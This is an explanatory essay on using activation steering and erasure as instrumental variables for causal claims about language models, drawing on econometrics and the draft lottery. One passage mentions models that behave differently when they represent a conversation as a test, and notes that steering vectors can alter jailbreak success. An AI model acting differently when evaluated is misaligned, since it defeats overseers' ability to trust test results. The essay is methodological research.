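# Steering and Erasure as Imperfect Instruments: Bounds and Sensitivity Analysis for Causal Claims about Language Models

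## Editing activations and using instruments: the two methods explained

A representation intervention is an edit to a language model's internal activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers use these edits to test whether a concept inside the model causes a behaviour. Suppose a chatbot refuses a request. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024), in *The Quest for the Right Mediator*, ask whether a concept of toxicity caused the refusal, or only a surface feature that tends to accompany toxicity, such as the mention of a demographic group. A refusal based on the concept is much more likely to hold up in new situations. Outputs alone often don't show which one caused the refusal, so researchers edit the activations to strengthen or weaken the supposed concept and check whether the refusals change.

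The edit may also change the refusals by some other route, and economists have long faced a problem that looks similar. They measure a treatment's effect using an instrumental variable, which shifts the treatment from outside, as a draft lottery pushes some men into the army. The method requires that the lottery affect the outcome only through army service. Where that is doubtful, economists can work out how wrong the answer could be. No published study seems to have fully applied those methods to an actual language model.

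### From text to vectors

A language model first cuts a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, a layer has two parts: an attention module, which brings in information from other positions in the text, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on one position at a time. Each part computes an update and adds it to the vector already there. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write this as a running sum. Simplified, for layer ℓ:

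h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + attention update + MLP update

After the last layer, the model turns the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. In *Steering the Language Axis*, Srivastav (2026) edited seven models, including Qwen 3.5-2B, a small open model with 24 layers and 2,048 numbers per position. The 27-billion-parameter model in the same family has 64 layers and 5,120 numbers per position.

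Single entries in these vectors are hard to interpret because one entry often responds to several unrelated concepts, so researchers look for directions instead. A direction is a vector v, here always of length one, and the product h·v (multiply entry by entry, then add up) measures how far the activation h points along it. Saying that a model encodes a concept as a direction means that h·v rises and falls with the strength of the concept in the input, and that moving h along v changes the model's behaviour as one would expect for that concept.

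A common way to find v is to average the activations for two groups of prompts at a chosen layer and position, subtract one average from the other, and scale the result to length one. For refusal, the groups are prompts that the model refuses and matched prompts that it answers. Barez and colleagues describe a refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found this way in 2024. Edits along it strongly change how often models refuse. But the method returns a vector for any two groups of prompts, even if the concept has no direction of its own. Some concepts seem to lie along curved surfaces, and even where a single direction works well, the model may also represent refusal in other layers and components. Barez and colleagues treat the idea that concepts are directions as a useful approximation that holds in some settings.

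### Steering, erasure and patching

An invented example with two numbers instead of 2,048 illustrates the three edits. Let h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8). The reading is h·v = 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.

Steering adds a multiple of the direction to the activation:

h' = h + αv

With α = 3, the activation becomes (3.8, 3.4) and the reading rises from 2 to 5. Because v has length one, the reading always moves by exactly α. Srivastav steered Qwen 3.5-2B from English towards Chinese. Without the edit, the model produced almost no Chinese. With a strong push at layer 18, Chinese characters made up 99.4% of the output, compared with 2.7% when he pushed equally hard in a random direction. This comparison rules out the explanation that any push of this size would have the same effect, but it doesn't show what else the language direction encodes besides language.

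Erasure by projection removes whatever part of the activation lies along v:

h' = h − (h·v)v

Here (2, 1) becomes (0.8, −0.6), and the reading is 0. The part of the activation at right angles to v does not change. A reading of zero does not necessarily mean the concept is absent, because zero may be an unusual value for that model. Srivastav avoids this problem by measuring from the average activation, so his erasure gives every input the average reading.

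Patching replaces an activation, or part of it, with the one from another input. If a second prompt produces g = (−1, 2), a full patch simply sets h' = g. A narrower patch swaps only the part along v:

h' = h + (g·v − h·v)v

This gives (1.4, 0.2), which has a reading of 1, the same as the second prompt's. A full patch at least inserts a vector that the model computed for some real text, whereas *Causal Abstraction* (2023) points out that steering can push activations outside the range that any input produces.

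### Why reading a concept is not enough

Detecting a concept in the activations with a probe is simpler than editing them. A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on activations with known labels. In the simplest case, they fit a weight vector w and a constant b so that w·h + b separates examples with the concept from those without it. If the probe classifies new examples accurately, the activations contain information about the concept.

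The model may not use that information, since later layers may never read it. The probe may also have learned a stand-in, such as word frequency, which is correlated with part of speech. A sufficiently flexible probe can even reach high accuracy by exploiting noise. Researchers can detect this last problem by training a second probe on random labels and checking that it does much worse, but that check doesn't show whether the model uses the information.

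A fair amount of evidence now suggests that the gap between what probes can decode and what affects a model's output is real. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe on the final layer recovered the right answer in 74% of the trials that a language model got wrong, 37 times the chance rate, so the information was present but did not decide the output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) finds mismatches in both directions in image models that count objects. In the final layer, probes easily read the count from the positions that show the objects, but patching those positions no longer affected the prediction. In the middle layers, patching flipped predictions even though the probes recovered little.

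*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) measures the difference for a true/false probe on the language model Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The study split the activations into many features and deleted some of them. Deleting features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of outputs. Deleting an equal number that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random features flipped 1%.

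An edit that has no effect on a model's behavior is only weak evidence that the concept it targets has none. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), a readout from the model's activations predicted quite well how settled its next action was (a rank correlation of 0.77), but steering produced the intended action in only 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random push. The paper rightly does not conclude that the representation is irrelevant, since the edits covered only particular layers and directions. After an erasure, the model may also hold a second copy of the information elsewhere.

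### The draft lottery

The standard teaching example of an instrument comes from labour economics. In *Lifetime Earnings and the Vietnam Era Draft Lottery* (1990), Joshua Angrist studied whether military service lowered men's later earnings. Comparing veterans with other men cannot show whether it did, because men with poor civilian prospects were probably more likely to enlist and might have earned less even if they had not served.

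The draft lottery avoided this problem. Televised drawings gave every birthdate a number from 1 to 365, and the Defense Department later announced a ceiling: 195 for men born in 1950, 125 for 1951 and 95 for 1952. Only men with numbers at or below the ceiling were eligible to be drafted. Eligibility didn't fully determine who served, because many eligible men failed the medical or mental tests or had deferments, and many ineligible men volunteered. Among white men born in 1950, about 35% of the eligible served and 19% of the ineligible.

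Eligibility can stand in as an instrument for service if three assumptions hold, which van Kippersluis and Rietveld (2018), in *Beyond plausibly exogenous*, set out in a line each:

- Relevance: the instrument changes the treatment. Eligibility raised the rate of service by 16 percentage points.
- Independence: the instrument is unrelated to the other things that influence both treatment and outcome. A random drawing secures this, and the earnings of the two groups did not differ before the year in which they faced the draft.
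- Exclusion: the instrument affects the outcome only through the treatment. A low number must not change a man's earnings except by putting him in uniform.

People easily confuse the last two conditions, but a random drawing guarantees only independence. *Labour by Design* (Hull, Kolesár and Walters, 2022) gives the example of a draft-eligible man who temporarily leaves the country to avoid the draft, which changes his later earnings. His lottery number was random, but it affected his earnings through a route other than military service.

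College was the more serious worry, because students could defer service. Angrist cites an estimate that the draft raised college enrolment by 6 to 7 percent. His own tests showed no link between lottery numbers and characteristics other than veteran status. He added that any link with schooling would make his estimate of the loss too small, because schooling raises earnings. *A Cautionary Tale about Control Variables in IV Estimation*, a later re-examination, concludes that the lottery probably violates exclusion through these deferments.

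Angrist and Chen, in *Long-term Consequences of Vietnam-era Conscription*, find that service markedly increased schooling after the war, apparently because the GI Bill paid for it, and that the earnings loss was close to zero by 2000. This schooling, by contrast, resulted from service, so it is part of the effect of service and violates no assumption. Exclusion would fail if the lottery changed men's education other than through service.

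### The ratio estimator

Two comparisons are now available, both protected by the random drawing. The effect of eligibility on service is the first stage. The effect of eligibility on earnings is the reduced form. The estimator divides the second by the first:

effect of the treatment = reduced form / first stage

Among white men born in 1950, those who were draft-eligible earned on average $488 less in 1981 than those who were not, after a correction for the cap on recorded earnings. That gap is an average over all eligible men, but the lottery changed whether a man served for only about 16 in every hundred. If service explains the whole gap, the average loss among those 16 is 488 / 0.159, or roughly $3,070. In 1978 dollars, Angrist puts it at about $2,200, with a standard error of nearly $1,100, so the estimate from a single cohort and year is weak evidence on its own. Across cohorts and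 years, he estimates that white veterans lost around 15% of their earnings, but he found no statistically significant loss for nonwhite veterans.

The algebra shows what each assumption contributes. Write Z for the instrument, X for the treatment and Y for the outcome. Following van Kippersluis and Rietveld, with their first-stage coefficient written as π:

X = πZ + V

Y = βX + γZ + ε

Here β is the effect of interest, γ is any direct effect of the instrument on the outcome, and V and ε collect everything else. Substituting the first line into the second gives

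Y = (γ + βπ)Z + (ε + βV)

Independence means that Z is unrelated to the terms in the last bracket, so the difference in average outcomes with and without the instrument is γ + βπ. The corresponding difference in average treatment is π, so the ratio of the two is β + γ/π. Relevance means that π is not zero, and exclusion means that γ is zero, so the ratio equals β. If exclusion fails, the error is γ/π, which is larger when the first stage is weak. For example, if π is 0.15, a direct effect of $100 biases the estimate by $667.

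These equations give every man the same β, which is implausible. Imbens and Angrist (1994) showed what the ratio means when the effect varies. Some men would serve whatever their lottery number, and others would never serve. Under exclusion, the lottery changes nothing for either group, so neither contributes to the reduced form or the first stage. The whole difference comes from compliers, men who serve if eligible and don't otherwise, and the ratio is the average effect among them. The lottery provides no information about the effect on men who would volunteer anyway. This interpretation also requires monotonicity, the assumption that no man would serve only if ineligible.

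### The edit and the concept

Suppose an experimenter tosses a coin for each prompt and steers the model along the refusal direction if it lands heads. Z is whether the edit happens, X is the value of the concept that the model represents, and Y is whether the model refuses. Independence holds by construction because the coin decides Z, a guarantee that most instruments in economics lack. Relevance can be measured, but this requires a probe to estimate the concept's value, whereas army records list who served.

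The coin flip does not guarantee exclusion, because the edit may affect the answer through something other than the concept. The edit changes a few thousand numbers that the experimenter hopes represent the concept, but it may also shift other concepts, alter the format of the answer, or put the model in a state that no text would produce. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) makes the related point that a steering vector can change the answer without recreating the activation the model would have computed itself. A rise in refusals after heads therefore shows, up to sampling error, that the edit caused refusals, but not how much of the rise went through the concept. Economists developed bounds and sensitivity analyses to address how much of an effect goes through the intended route, here the concept, and how large the remainder would have to be to overturn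 the causal claim. Whether those methods can do this for a language model depends first on whether an edited activation has the structure of an instrument.

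## Does an intervention on activations have the structure of an instrument?

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a chatbot refuses requests because it represents them as harmful. She collects several thousand prompts and tosses a coin for each one. If it lands heads, she steers the model along a "harmful request" direction while it processes the prompt. She then uses a validation probe, trained separately from the steering direction, to classify the request as harmful or harmless from the activations at a later layer. Finally, she records whether the model refuses. As before, steering is Z and refusal is Y, but X is now the probe's classification. The shares below are invented.

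| Probe reading and response | Steering off | Steering on |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful, refuses | 0.16 | 0.53 |
| Harmful, answers | 0.04 | 0.17 |
| Harmless, refuses | 0.14 | 0.07 |
| Harmless, answers | 0.66 | 0.23 |

Steering raises the share of runs in which the model represents the request as harmful from 0.20 to 0.70, so the first stage is 0.50. It raises the refusal rate from 0.30 to 0.60, so the reduced form is 0.30. Dividing the reduced form by the first stage gives 0.60. If steering is a valid instrument, representing a request as harmful makes refusal 60 percentage points more likely in the runs where steering changed the representation.

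### The premises

Nobody seems to have published a list of what must hold for that conclusion to follow from an edit to activations. Translated from the draft lottery, the argument needs five premises:

1. The coin toss is unrelated to everything else that affects the run.
2. "The model represents the request as harmful" is a single, well-defined variable.
3. Steering changes that variable in some runs.
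4. Steering never changes it from harmful to harmless.
5. Steering affects refusal only through that variable.

The coin flip guarantees the first premise, and the probe can test the third, which sometimes fails in practice. The design does not guarantee any of the other three.

If all five premises hold, she can calculate more than the ratio from the table. Twenty percent of runs read as harmful without steering, and since no run moves the wrong way, they would also read as harmful with it. Thirty percent read as harmless even with steering. The remaining 50% switch, and the 0.60 applies only to them. Steering raises the share of runs that read as harmful and end in refusal from 0.16 to 0.53. The extra 0.37 can only come from runs that switched, so 0.37 / 0.50 = 74% of those runs end in refusal when the model represents the request as harmful. The share that reads as harmless and ends in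 refusal falls from 0.14 to 0.07, so 0.07 / 0.50 = 14% of the same runs end in refusal when it doesn't, a difference of 60 points.

This restriction matters for safety claims because a developer probably cares most about the prompts that the model already represents as harmful, and those contribute nothing to the estimate. The model refuses them 80% of the time, but steering upwards doesn't show how often it would refuse them if it represented them as harmless. Erasing the concept would change how the model represents exactly these prompts, so a steering experiment and an erasure experiment on the same model can produce different ratios even if both edits are valid instruments.

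Steering may violate premise 4, monotonicity, even though it raises the reading along v by the same amount in every run. The probe reads a later layer, and the layers in between may respond differently to the same change on different prompts. Suppose steering switches 55% of runs to harmful and 5% to harmless. The first stage is still 0.55 − 0.05 = 0.50. If the concept raises refusals by 0.60 in the larger group and has no effect in the smaller one, the reduced form is 0.55 × 0.60 = 0.33 and the ratio is 0.66, which is more than the effect in either group.

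A developer can run every prompt twice, once with steering and once without, and count the prompts for which steering shifts the run in the wrong direction. An economist studying the draft lottery can't count the men who would serve only if ineligible, because each man draws only one number.

### What the coin toss settles

Without steering, the model refuses 80% of the requests that read as harmful and 17.5% of those that read as harmless. This 62.5-point gap doesn't show that the concept affects refusal, because a word such as "explosive" could lead the model both to represent the request as harmful and, through a separate association with the word, to refuse it. The coin toss removes this problem for the effect of steering, since prompts with the word are as likely to get heads as prompts without it. The 30-point rise is therefore an effect of steering.

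The developer's claim, however, is about the concept in ordinary operation, when the prompt sets its value and nobody adds a vector. *A Causal Explainable Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2024) makes this easy to miss by comparing the prompt pairs used to build a steering vector to a randomised controlled trial, because the two prompts in a pair have the same meaning and differ only in the attribute of interest. Even if that procedure worked perfectly, it would justify how researchers built the vector without showing that the vector acts on the output through the attribute.

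Researchers have steered models along a direction for evaluation awareness, a model's representation that the current conversation is a test, and found that the models' behaviour in tests became more like their behaviour in deployment. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that attributing a change in safety behaviour to awareness requires assuming that steering changes awareness and that awareness then changes the behaviour. But steering vectors for quite different properties can alter how often jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around safety training) succeed, because the vectors overlap with a refusal direction. Randomising which runs are steered can't detect this overlap, because every steered run receives the overlapping part of the vector along with the intended part.

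*Interventions and Causal Inference*, by Eberhardt and Scheines, distinguishes hard interventions, which completely determine the target variable, from soft ones, which shift it but leave its other causes in effect. For example, if people are given an extra $10,000 a year, their income still depends on education and family background. Steering is a soft intervention because it adds a fixed amount to whatever the prompt produced. The wording of the prompt therefore still influences the concept value in steered runs, so comparing harmful with harmless readings among those runs (76% against 23% refusals) is no safer than comparing them among unsteered runs.

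Erasure and directional patching are hard interventions on the reading along v, because they overwrite the value that the prompt produced. If that reading were the concept itself, the developer could assign values at random and compare refusals directly, without a ratio. The ratio becomes useful when the edit only partly shifts the concept, as measured by a separate probe.

A soft intervention can still serve as an instrument. In *The Similarity of Causal Inference in Experimental and Non-Experimental Studies*, Scheines shows that in linear models the ratio estimator then recovers the effect of X on Y, even if a hidden factor influences both.

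The best-known philosophical definition of an intervention, James Woodward's from 2003, is stricter because it requires the intervention to override all other causes of X. Eberhardt, in *Direct Cause*, points out that this admits only "surgical" interventions. Reiss (2005), in *Causal Instrumental Variables and Interventions*, argues that the requirement is too strong for practical work. His example is Angrist's draft study, in which the lottery made military service more likely but left the other causes of service in place. His definition of a causal instrument drops the requirement and keeps causal versions of relevance, independence and exclusion. Steering fits this definition much better than Woodward's.

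Both definitions still include the exclusion restriction. It rules out cases like one in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability*, where patients recover faster because of a placebo effect rather than the drug they took.

### Is the concept one variable?

Unlike army service, "represents the request as harmful" is a construct whose value depends on the labels the developer used to train the probe and the threshold she chose.

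The construct may also lump together things with different effects. Spirtes and Scheines, in *Causal Inference of Ambiguous Manipulations*, give a hypothetical example in which LDL cholesterol causes heart disease and HDL cholesterol prevents it, but researchers know only about total cholesterol. A medium total can mean high HDL with low LDL, in which case the probability of heart disease is 0.1, or low HDL with high LDL, in which case it is 0.8. Given their other numbers, the rate in the whole population is about 0.48. Setting total cholesterol to "medium" can therefore prevent a lot of disease or cause a lot, depending on which diet or drug the researchers use. A randomised trial would find one of these effects, but its results would not show that reaching the same total another way could reverse it.

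"Harmful request" could easily be a total of this kind. It might combine "the topic is dangerous" with "the user means harm", and the model might refuse mainly because of the second. If steering mostly raises the first, while ordinary harmful prompts raise both, the ratio will understate the concept's effect in ordinary use. This can happen even if exclusion holds and the whole effect of steering runs through something the probe counts as harmfulness.

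Spirtes and Scheines also describe a harmless version, in which only total cholesterol affects heart disease, so every way of reaching a given total has the same effect. The developer could check for this by raising the concept value in several ways and comparing the results. There is probably no general method for choosing variables that avoid the problem. *Well-Defined Interventions and Causal Variable Choice* expresses doubt that anyone will ever find a definition and a selection procedure that settle the question.

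Activations also constitute the concept value, rather than causing it the way a draft lottery number causes army service. The philosophy paper *Why there isn't inter-level causation in mechanisms* (2015) explains this relation between a mechanism and its parts using "fat-handed" interventions, which act on several things at once. When the developer edits an activation vector, she changes the concept value and its parts together, and later layers take the parts as input. So "through the concept" has to mean something like "through the part of the change that constitutes the concept", and someone has to specify which part that is, a question that doesn't arise with the draft.

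Unlike an economist, however, the developer can look inside her system. The textbook condition for a valid instrument is that it is unrelated to the error term. Reiss observes that econometricians cannot test this statistically, because the error term is by definition unobserved. In a neural network, as *Causal Abstraction* emphasises, researchers can measure and change every low-level variable with perfect precision.

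A developer can partly test exclusion by running each prompt with and without steering, holding the sampling randomness fixed, and selecting the prompts for which the probe gives the same reading both times. Steering didn't change X in those runs, so if the model switches from answering to refusing, steering has apparently affected refusal by another route. The test adapts a familiar idea from economics, but economists can't observe the same case both with and without the intervention.

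It has a weakness that again comes from the construct. Steering might raise the probe's score from 0.10 to 0.45, which still counts as harmless if the threshold is 0.50. If refusal responds to the strength of the concept, the model may then refuse because of the concept even though the developer's recorded X never changed. She can reduce this problem by using the score itself instead of the yes-or-no reading. She can also train probes for other concepts and check whether steering changes their scores. She can't rule out every other route from steering to refusal, because even perfect measurements of several thousand numbers don't show what the numbers represent.

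### Two rival descriptions

The instrument view competes with causal mediation analysis, an established way of describing these experiments that Mueller and colleagues use to organise the whole field. In mediation analysis, the input is the cause, the output is the effect, and the activations in between are mediators. Researchers measure a mediator's importance by its indirect effect. They run the model on an input and record an output measure, such as the probability of refusal, then run it again with the mediator set to another value and take the difference.

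Another version of the analysis treats the edit as the cause. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) studied models that could abstain from a question, and steered them towards high or low confidence at four strengths in each direction. It examines how much steering changes abstention by moving confidence from the "abstain" option to the concrete answers, and how much by changing the rule that turns confidence into a decision to abstain. Mediation analysis measures both pathways, but if steering is the instrument and confidence is the treatment, the second pathway violates exclusion.

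Mediation analysis allows steering to have a direct effect but assumes that nothing unmeasured influences both the mediator and the outcome, whereas the instrument view allows such influences but assumes that there is no direct effect. In the invented table, 17.5% of the runs that read as harmless end in refusal without steering, and 23% do with it. If the five premises hold, steering has no direct effect, and the rate rises because steering changes which prompts are in the group. It moves out the runs that switch, which refuse only 14% of the time when they read as harmless, and leaves runs that refuse 23% of the time with or without steering. A simple mediation analysis would instead count the rise as a direct effect of steering.

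Running the same prompts in both conditions helps mediation analysis a good deal, because each prompt is compared with itself and differences between prompts cancel out. The confidence study makes a within-item correction of this kind. However, unmeasured side effects of steering don't cancel out, and they are equally a problem for the instrument view.

In Scheines's account, an intervention is fat-handed if it affects the outcome by some route other than its target. If the other route runs through a variable that researchers can measure, such as the length of the model's answers, they can account for it and still learn something about the target. Scheines calls an intervention that acts directly on the outcome "fatal to causal inference".

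Taken literally, that verdict would rule out nearly every steering experiment, because an edit that shifts thousands of numbers almost certainly has some effect outside its target, however small. The instrument view shows how much such an effect matters. If the concept's effect is constant, the ratio is off by the direct effect divided by the first stage. In the invented example, a direct effect of 0.01 on the refusal rate would lower the estimate only from 0.60 to 0.58, while one of 0.20 would lower it to 0.20. Both edits are fat-handed, but the developer's conclusion holds up well in the first case and is seriously weakened in the second. Under either rival description, she could not do this calculation unless she had measured the other routes.

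### What researchers should have to state

Several researchers have recently argued that researchers in interpretability, the study of how models work internally, make causal claims without saying what those claims depend on. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, ask researchers to state their estimand, intervention class and equivalence class. The estimand is the exact quantity that would answer the question. The intervention class is the set of edits needed to estimate it. The equivalence class contains all the hypotheses that researchers cannot tell apart with the available evidence.

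The invented experiment fits this scheme fairly well. The estimand is the average effect of the represented harmfulness on refusal, among runs that steering switches. The intervention class consists of additions of a certain size along a certain direction at a certain layer. For the equivalence class, assume again that the concept has the same effect β in every run, and write γ for the direct effect of steering. The experiment then establishes only that

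0.50β + γ = 0.30

A concept effect of 0.60 with no direct effect satisfies this equation. So does a concept effect of 0.40 with a direct effect of 0.10, and so does a concept with no effect at all, if steering raises refusals by 0.30 on its own. More data of the same kind would make the 0.50 and the 0.30 more precise but would never choose between these possibilities. Only the exclusion restriction, or some weaker assumption about γ, can do that. (The steering direction itself may not be unique either, as *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues.)

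Joshi and colleagues sort claims with Judea Pearl's causal ladder, which separates associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about a single case. In their example, finding that a layer's activations predict refusal supports the claim that refusal can be decoded from that layer. If editing those activations changes refusal, that supports the claim that intervening there matters under the tested conditions, but not the claim that anyone has found *the* refusal mechanism. They call a steering vector that reliably shifts behaviour a "control handle". Claiming that the model represents the concept means claiming that the vector corresponds to a variable in the model's own computation, which requires further evidence, such as showing that the vector works on other kinds of prompts.

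In these terms, the gap of 62.5 points between harmful and harmless readings is an association, and the rise of 30 points is the effect of an intervention. The 0.60 is the effect of changing only the concept, an intervention that nobody carried out.

In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than their evidence allows. They attribute much of this to loose terminology. Verbs such as "encodes" and "mediates" sound causal, but it's often unclear whether researchers meant them that way.

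Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position*, make the narrower demand that any paper with a causal claim disclose its identification assumptions, the conditions under which the data determine the causal quantity. None of the ten interpretability papers they audited had a section on these assumptions. Six discussed them partially and four didn't state them. Eight of the ten used a validation measure, such as the size of a patching effect, at least partly in place of a reason why that measure supports the causal claim. The other two were about how such measures fail.

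Their second audit, of 30 papers, again found no dedicated section, but this is weak evidence because the two coders worked from titles, abstracts and publication details, where a section in the main text would rarely appear. They also often disagreed about what counts as partial disclosure (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.26), and the number of papers that substituted a validation measure for an argument was 19 or 26, depending on how one resolved their disagreements. The first audit used full texts but had a single coder and a hand-picked sample. Lin and Liu acknowledge that neither audit measures how common the problem is. Still, the ten papers include some of the most prominent work in the field, so the omission is not limited to obscure papers.

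Lin and Liu propose that authors say whether a claim is causal, name the strategy that identifies it, list the assumptions, test or stress at least one, and explain how the conclusions would change if the assumptions failed. They take this practice from econometrics but explicitly decline to adopt instrumental variables or any other particular framework. That makes the norm easier to adopt, and a mediation analysis could satisfy it as well as an instrumental-variables analysis could.

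It also gives no method for the hardest item on the list. A researcher can nominally comply by writing that her conclusion "would weaken" if steering had side effects. Lin and Liu acknowledge the risk of boilerplate and suggest that reviewers watch for it. If the researcher treats the edit as an instrument, she has to say how large the side effects could be before her conclusion changes.

### When control is enough

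Some researchers doubt that any of this is necessary. In a 2025 argument for pragmatic interpretability, which Joshi and colleagues discuss, Neel Nanda and colleagues propose judging methods by their performance on measurable tasks that stand in for an ultimate goal. If steering reliably makes a model refuse dangerous requests, it may not matter much whether it works through a concept of harm. Lin and Liu accept a version of this view, since their norm applies only to papers that use causal language. Engineers can avoid the norm by describing their results without causal language.

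Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a stand-in task is informative only if it rules out internal explanations that would succeed on that task but fail on the real goal. They cite model edits that stop working when someone paraphrases the prompt, and steering vectors and probes that become unreliable on unfamiliar inputs.

The pragmatists are right about a developer who plans to deploy the steering vector itself on prompts like those she tested. She needs only the reduced form to predict that refusals will rise by 30 points, whether or not exclusion holds, though she should also check what else the vector does to the answers. But she might instead leave the model unedited and use the probe as an alarm, on the theory that the model refuses when it represents a request as harmful, so a low reading warns of a failure to refuse. Or she might want to predict what happens after further training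 weakens the representation. Nobody adds a vector in either case, so any part of the 30 points that came from the vector's side effects will be missing. She needs to know the effect of the concept, which she can't infer from how reliably the vector controls the model.

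## Does the edit change the concept? Relevance and its measurement

In the invented refusal experiment, the evidence for relevance is a first stage of 0.50, which the developer measured with a probe. She divides by this number to estimate the concept's effect, so any error in it carries over to the estimate. Some probes would also register a change even if the edit had not changed the concept.

### A change that is guaranteed in advance

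If a researcher also uses the steering direction v as the probe, the reading rises by exactly α on every prompt, whatever v represents, so a random direction would also pass this test.

Zhou, McCoy and Frank (2026), in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables*, edited verb bias, a verb's preference for one sentence structure over another ("give the child the ball" or "give the ball to the child"). They fitted a regression that predicts verb bias from a vector, then moved each vector until the regression predicted their chosen value. At full strength, the edit always succeeds by this measure, because the same regression is used to set the target and to check the result. They sensibly base their conclusion on behaviour instead. When they reversed the biases, the relation between a verb's bias and the model's preferred structure also reversed. This is a reduced-form result, the effect of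 the edit on behaviour, and doesn't by itself show how far the edit changed verb bias.

Training a separate probe on other data removes most of this circularity. But adding αv to the activations changes the output of a linear probe with weights w at the same layer by α(w·v) for every prompt, which can be calculated without running the model. This change shows whether the two directions agree but doesn't measure how the edit affects the model's later computation.

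A probe at a later layer is better because it reads activations that the model computed after the edit. However, the added αv stays in the running sum, so the later probe partly reads the edit itself. Its reading changes by α(w·v) plus whatever the layers in between contributed. The developer can subtract α(w·v) to see whether the model itself responded.

### Completeness and selectivity

The most developed scheme for grading such edits comes from Canby, Davies and colleagues (2025), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* They distinguish counterfactual edits, which try to give a property a different value, from removal edits, which try to leave it with none. A validation probe returns a probability for each value of the property. They then compare these probabilities with the ones a perfect edit would produce, using the total variation distance δ (half the sum of the absolute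 differences):

completeness of a counterfactual edit = 1 − δ(after, goal)

completeness of a removal edit = 1 − [k/(k − 1)] × δ(after, uniform)

selectivity = 1 − δ(after, before)/m

A counterfactual edit should give the new value a probability of 1, and a removal should give all k values equal probability. Selectivity applies to properties that the edit should leave unchanged, and m is the largest distance possible given the probabilities before the edit. Canby and colleagues average each score over many test activations and take the harmonic mean of the two averages, which they call reliability. An edit that does nothing therefore can't get a high reliability score through perfect selectivity alone.

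Suppose an edit is meant to change a noun from singular to plural, and the probe then gives plural a probability of 0.9 (these numbers are invented). The distance from the goal is 0.1, so completeness is 0.9. If the edit were meant to remove number altogether, the same reading would be 0.4 away from an even split, and completeness would be 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the probe for another noun meanwhile moves from 0.8 plural to 0.6, the distance is 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, so selectivity is 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 0.75.

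The test case is subject-verb agreement. In "the boy with the keys ___ the door", a model should rank "locks" above "lock" because the subject, "boy", is singular. The grammatical number of "keys" should not affect the verb, so it serves as the property the edit should leave alone. Canby and colleagues used 40% of their Wikipedia sentences to train validation probes, another 40% to train the probes that define the edits, and the rest for testing. If the numbers of the two nouns are correlated in the training text, a probe trained to detect one may partly detect the other, so they sampled the validation data to make the two independent. They left the correlation in the data used to train the edit probes, because researchers often can't remove it in practice.

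The published version covers BERT, GPT-2 and three Pythia models, all small and old by current standards. The 2024 preprint by Canby and colleagues gives these scores for BERT's final layer, with each method at its most reliable strength:

| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | linear, counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
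| AutoAttack | nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| PGD | nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.73 | 0.39 | 0.51 |
| INLP | linear, removal | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | linear, removal | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

The three nonlinear methods change the activation, within a fixed distance, to best move a nonlinear probe's prediction towards the new value. AlterRep pushes the activation across the boundaries of linear classifiers, and INLP uses the same classifiers to project the property out.

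Both versions report that every method trades completeness against selectivity, so that beyond some edit strength, improving one worsens the other. In the preprint, nonlinear edits were more reliable in BERT's layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep was more reliable in layers 10 to 12, but the published version concludes that nonlinear edits are almost always more reliable. A researcher choosing a method should probably measure completeness and selectivity on her own model rather than rely on either ranking.

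Canby and colleagues designed these scores to compare methods, but for counterfactual edits completeness translates fairly directly into a first stage. Such an edit aims at a value the input doesn't have, so an accurate probe gives that value a probability near 0 before the edit, and completeness is roughly the increase in that probability. This doesn't hold for removal. If half the inputs start at a probability of 0.95 and half at 0.05, a perfect removal moves them all to 0.50. Completeness is 1, but the first stage is zero because the changes cancel out. The developer would have to analyse the two halves separately.

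Selectivity is only partial evidence about exclusion. It covers only the properties for which someone has trained a probe, here just one. It also doesn't show whether the behaviour depends on those properties, so a small change in one of them may account for the whole result, and a large change may have no effect on it.

For this reason, reliability is the wrong score for choosing an instrument. It weights completeness and selectivity equally, but an edit with a first stage of 0.3 and no direct effect gives the right ratio, while a complete edit with large side effects may not. INLP scores below FGSM on reliability but could still be the better instrument. The published finding that more complete and reliable edits change behaviour more is also ambiguous, because both a stronger first stage in a valid instrument and larger side effects should produce it. In the preprint, the nonlinear methods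 damaged BERT's accuracy most at strengths beyond their most reliable setting, where selectivity was much lower.

Validation probes also have weaknesses that their accuracy doesn't reveal. The nonlinear edits search for changes that alter one probe's output, and a validation probe of the same type may share the weakness those changes exploit. Completeness could then be high because the edit changed both probes' outputs without changing the model's representation of the concept.

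A probe may also detect wording instead of the concept. In *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, Zolfaghari (2026) trained pairs of models, one on correct answers and one on plausible wrong ones. Probes distinguished the two models' activations almost perfectly, with an AUC (the chance of correctly ranking two random examples, one from each model) of at least 0.9997. On paraphrases of the questions, the AUC fell to between 0.52 and 0.59, where 0.50 is guessing. Testing a probe only on the original phrasing would not reveal this failure.

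### Why erasure is harder

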